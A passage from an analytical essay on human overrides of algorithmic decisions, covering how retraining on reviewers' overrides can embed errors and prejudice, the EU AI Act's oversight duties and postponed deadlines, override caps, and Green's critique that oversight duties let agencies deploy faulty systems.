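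Some of the lessons are wrong. If developers retrain the detector on the final answers of the leader whose overrides raised the number of right answers from 80 in 100 to 82, it will learn something useful from 12 of the examples, perhaps that a forearm beside a slab means a person. It will learn the leader's mistakes from another 10. A further 8 are the detector's own errors, which the leader let stand and which now look like confirmed successes. The developers can't use the data to tell the useful examples from the mistaken ones.

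Retraining can also build one reviewer's prejudice into the model. The imaginary reviewer who distrusted people from Southside shifted errors onto them without changing overall accuracy. A model trained on those decisions might give Southside answers lower scores in every office that uses it, even after the reviewer has retired, and a check of overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the change. If the reviewer keeps overriding Southside answers, the same prejudice affects them twice, through the model's score and through the override.

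An update to the detector can also cause operators' knowledge to be counted twice. If the detector has learned from its operators to give higher scores in rubble, an operator who still raises those scores out of habit will overshoot. Operators need to know what an update has changed, and their track records with the old version may no longer apply.

Training on checked outcomes is safer than training on overrides, which developers can instead use to decide what to check. They can also compare overrides across groups and operators before adding any to the training data. This approach is slower than copying the experts, and the outcome data is incomplete because crews don't dig everywhere.

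### What the rules require

The duty in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act to let people disregard or override a high-risk system's output does not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation postponed the duties for standalone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, education and migration control, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. The regulation did not change the requirement for human oversight. A second deadline for high-risk systems follows in August 2028. Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the postponement only gives the EU more time.

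The Act leaves most of the override's design open. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Act gives companies detailed obligations but little practical guidance on meeting them. The power to override is also not enough by itself, and it was not enough at Kenwood even though the reviewers used it correctly within two minutes.

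Agencies in corrections and child welfare often regulate overrides. Federal probation officers need a supervisor's approval to change a risk level, and according to Green, Allegheny County requires both a written justification and a supervisor's approval. Green says researchers still need to evaluate these measures.

An agency could also cap the share of cases its staff may override. Federal probation officers changed 10.6% of risk levels, so a 5% cap would have roughly halved their changes. It would have limited the damage without making officers any better at choosing whom to reclassify.

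Some official guidance instead encourages overrides. Green found documents warning that if people agree with an algorithm too often, its decisions should legally count as fully automated. Staff who want to satisfy such a rule have to disagree regularly, whether or not the system is wrong. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases and its reviewers feel obliged to override 10%, at least eight in ten of their overrides will be mistakes. A fixed minimum or maximum override rate makes sense only for a particular error rate, which changes when the system does.

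### Does a duty of oversight excuse bad systems?

Green mainly objects that duties of this kind can do harm even when agencies obey them. Of the 41 policy documents in Green's survey, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress human discretion and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. In Green's view, all three approaches let an agency adopt a faulty algorithm by assigning a person to oversee it. The public feels safer, though the evidence suggests that people usually override algorithms badly. Green argues that officials should improve or stop using any algorithm they wouldn't trust without frequent overrides.

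The person overseeing the system also becomes someone to blame when it fails. Green describes the wrongful arrest of a man in Detroit after facial recognition software matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the software and the city's police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The response to the Kenwood case was similar in that Omnilert maintained its system had worked as designed, and the school district promised more training for staff.

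The best reply comes from Allegheny County, where hotline workers investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low. Their decisions also had a smaller racial gap than the score alone would have produced. Green acknowledges the first finding but thinks studies in which people did worse outweigh it.

The Allegheny workers do show that oversight can succeed, at least where staff can read the original records and know the job without the tool. But they compensated for the fault one family at a time, and their corrections did nothing to make the county repair the software. Their success also doesn't answer Green's point that even reliable oversight would let agency leaders and vendors avoid blame for choosing a bad system.

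Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then submit that justification for public review and approval. In Allegheny County, that evidence came from a software fault after the tool was in use. Agencies could get such evidence earlier by giving workers past cases, some with deliberately wrong scores, and counting how many errors the workers catch and how many correct scores they overrule.
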